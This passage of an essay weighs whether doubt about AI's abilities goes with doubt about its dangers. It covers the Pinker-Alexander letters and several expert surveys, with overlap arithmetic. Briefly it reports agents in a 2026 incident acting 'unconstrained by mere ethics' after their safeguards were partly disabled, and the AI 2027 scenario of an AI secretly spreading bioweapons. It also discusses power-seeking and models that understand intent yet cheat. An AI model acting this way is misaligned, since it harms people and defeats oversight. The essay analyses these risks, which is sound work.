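| Trump | Named a task force after it | Called it a hoax | Allow some guardrails |

Newport, who is the most certain that superintelligence is out of reach, wants much more government action than Trump does.

### Pinker's doubts from 2018 to 2023

The longest argument of the autumn was between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had kept the counter-list of worried experts in 2015. Pinker's views go back to *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book about human progress, which argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a magic potion that a machine could have in any amount, when it is really a set of devices for solving particular problems. He saw each AI program as good at its own job and unable to switch to problems that nobody had built it for, which was a fair description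 in 2018.

Doubt about AI's abilities became less fair each year. In June 2022 Pinker joined a long email debate about whether ever larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. Alexander thought larger models would get such questions right and Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 later answered them correctly.

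In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. He also said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." The length of task that models can finish, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially since then.

### The two letters

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, after Pinker wrote posts that Alexander took to be calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and comparing himself to a duelist who fires his pistol into the ground. He wrote that he admired Alexander and had never called him names, but he stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios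 in which AI kills everyone, starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. Above the letter was a statement that AI's dangers were real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

Pinker then restated his case in four arguments, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, addressed them in order. The first was the argument about intelligence from *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker wrote that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

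Alexander's answer relied only on the claims that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that machines will at some point surpass people. He agreed that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody had a good argument that it would do so at any particular level, such as just below human ability. He then went through Pinker's record since 2019 and accused him of expecting progress to level off with every new model. He noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids flow.

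The record clearly supports Alexander. His point about the ceiling is also sound but limited, because not knowing where a ceiling is doesn't show that it is high. The results in mathematics are better evidence, because a machine that solves problems the best mathematicians couldn't solve for generations has passed human level in at least one demanding field.

Alexander was less convincing when he tried to show that intelligence is one thing. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Pinker has written about it himself. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats and across species, and said that AI models follow the same pattern, since the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. But cars have also become faster, safer and more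 comfortable together, because companies improved all these things at once, not because they share a single underlying quality. AI companies likewise train each new model with more data and computing power and on more kinds of task. Alexander replied that many of the skills improved without special training, which is some evidence for a common cause. But he doesn't need a common cause, because it makes no difference why the abilities that matter in a conflict improve, as long as they all keep improving.

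The second half of Pinker's first argument has held up better. A proof needs no laboratory, so AI's successes in mathematics show little about how fast a machine could learn what people can discover only by experiment. Kevin Kelly made the same point in his 2017 objection to "thinkism", and it has the same weakness here, since a machine could do harm with what people already know. The commentator Richard Hanania had argued for a different limit, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, he says an email discussion with Pinker helped shape his thinking on the subject. If Hanania is right, a machine could be much more intelligent than people but only a little more powerful.

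### What Pinker can keep

Much of Pinker's case doesn't depend on AI's abilities being limited. In the 2022 debate he objected to the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". He had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, and Yann LeCun and Tony Zador argued the same a year after the book. Someone can believe this about a machine of any ability, so greater capability alone won't refute it.

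The usual reply is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power can help a machine reach its goals even if the machine doesn't enjoy having it. This reply doesn't depend on AI's abilities either. Readers who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, complained that Pinker seemed not to know about the thesis. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't make a machine ambitious, but he would also have to show that its designers can either give it goals that power doesn't help with or reliably stop it from seeking power.

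One of Pinker's arguments has even become stronger as AI improved. He found it absurd to imagine a machine clever enough to turn the planet into paperclips but too stupid to realize that its owner didn't mean that. In 2018 no program understood ordinary requests well. Today's models do, and any of them could explain why turning the planet into paperclips is a bad idea. So advances in AI have made disaster by misunderstanding less likely, but a machine could still understand what people want and do something else, just as a student may know what an exam is for and still cheat.

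Pinker also thought it absurd that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. This argument was harder to make after the summer of 2026, because some of the trouble had happened during the tests. He seems to have lost confidence in at least one company. On November 18 he signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The complaint was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's February decision to drop its promise to pause on its own if necessary.

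Pinker could sign this without fearing extinction, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A company that says its product might kill everyone and builds it anyway is behaving badly by its own account, whether or not that account is true. But Pinker can't easily sign such a statement and also rely on engineers' good sense, unless he thinks that Anthropic is an exception or that outsiders will provide the good sense.

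Five days later, Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In it, he separated AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom, which he doesn't believe in. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI secretly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away.

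That last remark is a little unfair. The killing in the passage he quotes takes place in mid-2030, and the scenario's date of 2027 is for AI that takes over AI research. According to wennerberg, the forecasters said in their November 10 update that they still expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027 if nothing changed.

Pinker also objects to the odds themselves. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written as a letter from the novelist, quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a one in five chance of extinction. Pinker had written in September that bets should be about predictions that people can check, and nobody could collect on a bet about extinction. But some of the warnings can be tested. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November, in a post that wennerberg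 quotes, that there was "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, through death, enslavement or side effects such as a major war. If this doesn't happen, it will be only weak evidence against his estimate, since he gave a normal year about an 80% chance.

Both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, so Robbins teased them for quarreling over so little. But "regulate" can mean making a company publish its safety plan or making it stop training a model, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in four will accept far more expensive rules than someone who finds the idea preposterous.

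### How much AI's progress adds to the case for danger

Critics like Pinker lost the argument about what AI would be able to do. It doesn't follow that the people who fear AI won the other one. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, divide MIRI's case for danger into steps:

1. AI won't stop at human-level ability.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
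4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Only the first step is directly about how capable AI becomes. MIRI's evidence for it includes Go, where in about a year AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. The 2026 results are better evidence because mathematics is a much broader field than Go.

In terms of the earlier formula, the first step determines *p*, and the other three together make up *q*, the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives:

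$$q = P(\text{goals}) \times P(\text{wrong goals} \mid \text{goals}) \times P(\text{lethal} \mid \text{wrong goals})$$

Suppose a skeptic thinks these three chances are 80%, 25% and 50%, which makes *q* 10%. In 2015 the skeptic gave AI a 5% chance of going far beyond human ability in the coming decades, so the risk of catastrophe was 0.5%. If the news of 2026 raises the 5% to 90%, the risk becomes 9%, eighteen times as high. Someone who had doubted only AI's abilities should therefore be much more worried than before. Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 already expected powerful AI and put *q* close to zero, has hardly any reason to change his mind. MIRI's view differs from both. If each of the last three steps is 90% likely, *q* is 73%. AI's mathematics scores cannot show whether 10% or 73% is closer to the truth.

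Greater ability bears indirectly on the later steps. An agent that works on a programming job for a whole day has to keep to an aim and find ways around obstacles, which is some evidence for the second step. Companies now sell agents because they don't have to wait for instructions, whereas Kaplan thought that a superintelligence would just "sit there waiting for some input". The effects on the third step conflict. A more capable model understands better what people want, as Pinker would expect, but it is also better at appearing to want the same thing. On the fourth step, a more capable machine could do more harm, but the people and programs that defend against it would also be more capable.

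The best evidence on the third step comes from what AI systems do, so the summer's incidents mattered more than FrontierMath. Futrelle wrote that the agents in the largest incident showed no superhuman intelligence but were well coordinated, persistent and "unconstrained by mere ethics". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, thought that incident was more than halfway to AI taking over. Her estimate is a personal judgment of something nobody can measure, and OpenAI had partly switched off the agents' safeguards. Still, an investigation like hers can change a reasonable person's view of *q*, which progress in mathematics can't do by itself.

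AI's progress also changed *r*, the share of the risk that safety work can remove. Michael Littman's complaint that nobody tested safety researchers' deductions is now much weaker, because the researchers can run tests on machines that plan, use computers and sometimes break rules. Today's work is therefore more likely to be relevant to the machines they fear, but they also have less time left to do it.

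Some people who build AI accept the first step and reject the rest. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, so they are very unlikely to doubt AI's capabilities. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complained that their critics said their work would destroy the world but had no standard argument for them to answer. They also thought the critics' stories made too few testable predictions. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the three would accept only empirical evidence. Asking for such evidence is reasonable for the second and third steps, now that researchers can study real systems, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would test the fourth.

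## Do the two doubts go together? What surveys show

Marcus, LeCun, Newport and Pinker are well known partly because they write so much about AI, and their views may not be typical of the thousands of people who work on it. A survey can show how common each combination of views is only if the same people answer questions about both what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it will be. Researchers then have to cross-tabulate the answers by counting how many people gave each pair. Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey can't be used this way because he asked only about dates.

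### What two totals can't show

Suppose that in a survey of 200 experts, 25% say AGI will never arrive and 50% see a serious risk from AI. Those totals are consistent with all three of these results:

| | See serious risk, among the 50 who say "never" | See serious risk, among the other 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The doubts go together | 0 | 100 |
| The doubts are unrelated | 25 | 75 |
| The doubts pull apart | 50 | 50 |

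In the first row, nobody who rules out AGI is worried, and in the last row everybody who rules it out is. The share of experts who hold both views can be anything from 0 to 25%. More generally, if a share *a* of people hold one view and a share *b* hold another, then

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; \text{share holding both} \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

If a survey gives only separate totals for two views, readers can be sure that some respondents hold both only when the totals add up to more than 100%. For example, if 80% doubt that AGI is near and 70% see a serious risk, at least half must do both.

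Answers about danger also depend on whether the question assumes that AGI arrives. Suppose two experts both think AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrived, but one thinks AGI is 90% likely this century and the other thinks it is 5% likely. They should answer 9% and 0.5% if asked for the chance of a catastrophe from AGI this century, but both should answer 10% if asked to assume that AGI arrives. In the earlier formula, the first question measures *p* × *q* and the second measures *q* alone. The first question would therefore make the two doubts look closely linked even among people who agree on how dangerous AGI would be.

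### What AI researchers have said since 2016

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, asks both kinds of question in its surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be possible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher standard than AGI. It then asks the researchers to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

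*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the results of the first survey round, and Grace (2022) gives the results of the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) covers the third and largest round.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which such machines are 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
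| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) | | 14% | 9% |
| Want society to give safety research higher priority | 47% | just under 70% | 70% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third rounds, and the expected date moved 13 years earlier. The median estimate of the danger did not change, and the mean fell. AI Impacts also asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, without telling them to assume anything. The mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. So researchers' views as a group on how dangerous AI would be hardly changed, even though they revised their forecasts of its abilities a good deal.

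This suggests that the two beliefs are not closely tied, but the evidence is weak. None of the questions about danger that AI Impacts asked in both years had a deadline, so someone who moved their AGI forecast from 2060 to 2047 had no need to change their answer. People also like round numbers, and a median can stay at 5% while many of the answers around it change.

Support for safety research and the expected date of powerful AI changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose from 47% to nearly 70%, while the expected date moved by only one year. Many researchers evidently came to favor the work without expecting powerful AI any sooner.

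In 2016 the surveyed researchers' reservations were mostly about urgency. AI Impacts showed them Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced machine might pursue the wrong goal, and 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Their view was close to Andrew Ng's and Michael Littman's, except that these researchers mostly accepted the argument for the danger. By 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than those problems.

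When the 2016 results came out, Scott Alexander complained on Slate Star Codex that popular accounts conflated the questions of timing and danger. He cited earlier research that found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it risky. He then made a rough estimate. Half of the experts gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not to follow, and 70% accepted Russell's point. Multiplying the three gives 14% who believed that AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile". Alexander warned that he did not have each person's answers. Multiplying is valid only if the three beliefs are unrelated, which is the point in dispute, so the true share could have been anything from 0 to 40%.

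One comparison between groups suggests a possible link between expecting powerful AI sooner and worrying about it more. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that in all three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines sooner than those who took it in North America. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group educated in Asia also gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. But people educated on different continents differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show that the individuals with the earliest dates worried most.

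### How much the wording matters

Whether a researcher counts as a capability skeptic can easily depend on how a survey asks the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outdo people at every task, and others when machines would outdo people in every occupation. These should be nearly the same event, but the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Answers to the task question also varied with its form. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while the answers of those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

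Researchers' answers about danger varied less, and in 2023 the median was 5% or 10% on every version of the question. But Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower after people saw the odds of some rare events.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read through the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so people like him may be missing from the results. (There may be a bias in the dates as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are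 optimistic about the field's potential.)

AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk. It also found the same 5% median among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because people who have never thought about a question are especially likely to be influenced by its wording.

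Two groups with a stronger interest in the subject gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard, used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the audience put the chance at 50.5% on average, about three times the mean in AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

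The other group took part in a forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Ninety percent of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction. At least 65% must therefore have held both views. But Epoch AI describes the forecasters as roughly junior AI professionals whose opinions are common in the AI safety community. People often join that community because they hold both views, so the overlap is weak evidence about researchers elsewhere.

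### Doubting the method and still worrying

Many researchers doubt only that present methods will lead to AGI. In March 2025, an AAAI panel published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who responded, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% doubted the method and chose the more cautious aim.

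That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, since someone might choose the cautious aim only because they think AGI is out of reach. The survey also found that 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control AGI. At least 46% therefore both doubted present methods and opposed a halt, but someone who expects AGI next year might also oppose one. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

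Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about danger more directly. He emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Before giving the respondents anything to read, he asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements concern the two doubts.

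| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

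Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, while 73% disagreed or were neutral. If the same people responded to each statement, at least half of them wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe but did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI. Gary Marcus's combination of doubt about present methods and concern about risk is therefore common among the experts in this sample.

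The first statement gives a similar result. At least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is nearly half of those who thought AGI too far away. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because much weaker AI might cause a catastrophe. But the first statement is a poor measure of capability skepticism, because someone who thinks AGI is fifty years off but still worth worrying about has to disagree with it.

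It is also easy to agree that researchers should be "concerned". At least 20% of the sample agreed both with that and that the risks are overstated.

Safety researchers differed from other respondents on all four statements. They were more confident in present methods and more worried, as one would expect if the two doubts go together. However, their averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests there were only seven of them, and Field found most of them through the fellowship that paid for his study. People in industry were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away, yet slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. This is evidence against the two doubts going together, but there were fewer than twenty people in industry and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

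Field found that experts' opinions tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, while others saw it as an agent that would come to protect itself. The five statements with the strongest correlations were about goals, off switches, self-preservation and how seriously to take the risk. None was about when or how AGI would arrive. The main division in his sample was therefore the same as the one between Russell and Yann LeCun, who agreed that human-level machines were possible but argued about the off switch. Field also reports that agreement with "too far away" was highly correlated with other beliefs, so timing played some part.

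(People in the "tool" cluster also tended to favor "shorter AGI timelines", but Field had asked when people should build AGI, not when they would. Wanting AGI soon is a different matter from expecting it soon.)

He also suggests that many experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main steps in Bostrom's argument. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

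His own experiment gives the explanation little support. He randomly assigned each person to read a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a short excerpt is also very different from knowing the subject.

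### Two groups who expected the same machines

The Forecasting Research Institute took a more direct approach in a study published in 2024, bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk. The worried half were experts on AI or existential risk, and the skeptical half were mainly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute asked both groups how likely AI was to surpass people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work by 2100, and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe by then.

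| Median forecast for 2100 | Worried group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% | 0.12% |
| Second figure divided by the first | 23% | 0.13% |

The skeptics were slightly more confident than the worried group that powerful AI would arrive. The last row estimates *q*, the chance of catastrophe if such AI comes, by dividing one median by another. The two groups differ on *q* by a factor of about 170, and although the method is crude, no reasonable correction would close that gap. If the skeptics had been certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, unless the certainty also changed their minds about the danger.

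This is the clearest evidence that people can doubt the risks of AI without doubting its abilities. It can't show how often one doubt occurs without the other, because the institute chose people for their disagreement about risk, and 22 people are too few to represent anyone else.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause any of a wider set of disasters, including a huge fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. So the skeptics may be calmer about this century partly because they expect the world to change slowly even after powerful AI exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a similar doubt about speed, which people's answers about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 wouldn't reveal.

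The groups' views did not converge when they talked to each other. The institute had them look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. It expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

### The public

Polls of the general public seldom separate ability from danger. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Between 16% and 53% must have given both answers, a range too wide to be very useful.

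A cross-tabulation would not help much, because the question about control already combines the two issues. Someone might answer "unlikely" because they doubt AI will become so advanced, or because they trust people to control it however advanced it is. Hoes and Gilardi had a similar problem when they asked people how capable AI was of causing existential harm.

In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This suggests that many Americans consider AI both useful and dangerous, though finding a chatbot helpful is far from expecting AGI. The poll took place eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it does not measure how the public reacted to the warnings of autumn 2026.

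Researchers' opinions on policy have been easier to find since then. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. As with the 2023 pause letter, people can favor this for very different reasons, so a question about policy can't replace the two questions about belief.

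### The comparison that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a cross-tabulation of when researchers expect human-level AI and how dangerous they think it would be. AI Impacts collected suitable answers in 2023. In its survey, 1,714 people estimated when AI could do every task, 774 estimated when it could do every occupation, and nearly all participants also estimated the chance of an outcome like extinction. Grace and colleagues report the dates and the risk estimates separately. The data and code behind a later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, are public, so matching each person's date with their risk estimate should not take long.

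The most useful version would use the question that tells people to assume such machines will exist. If researchers who predicted late dates also gave low answers to that question, the two doubts would go together for some reason beyond arithmetic. Analysts would still have to check the result against more than one wording of the date question, because the dates for tasks and for occupations differ by almost seventy years.

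*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, which the group summed up in the title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even those researchers answered before AI's advances of 2026, so more recent answers would be better still. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them.

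A single survey can show only whether the two doubts occur in the same people. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers have to ask the same people again after they have learned something about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel that would allow this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about both the arrival of AGI and AI's overall effect on society, and repeated a question from the summer of 2025.

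The panel's experts had also disagreed about mathematics. In 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Events have since surprised the second group but not the first. If the second group has raised its estimates of the danger by more than the first, its earlier calm probably came partly from doubt about what AI could do. If it hasn't, that calm probably came from something else, such as confidence that people can keep a very capable machine under control.
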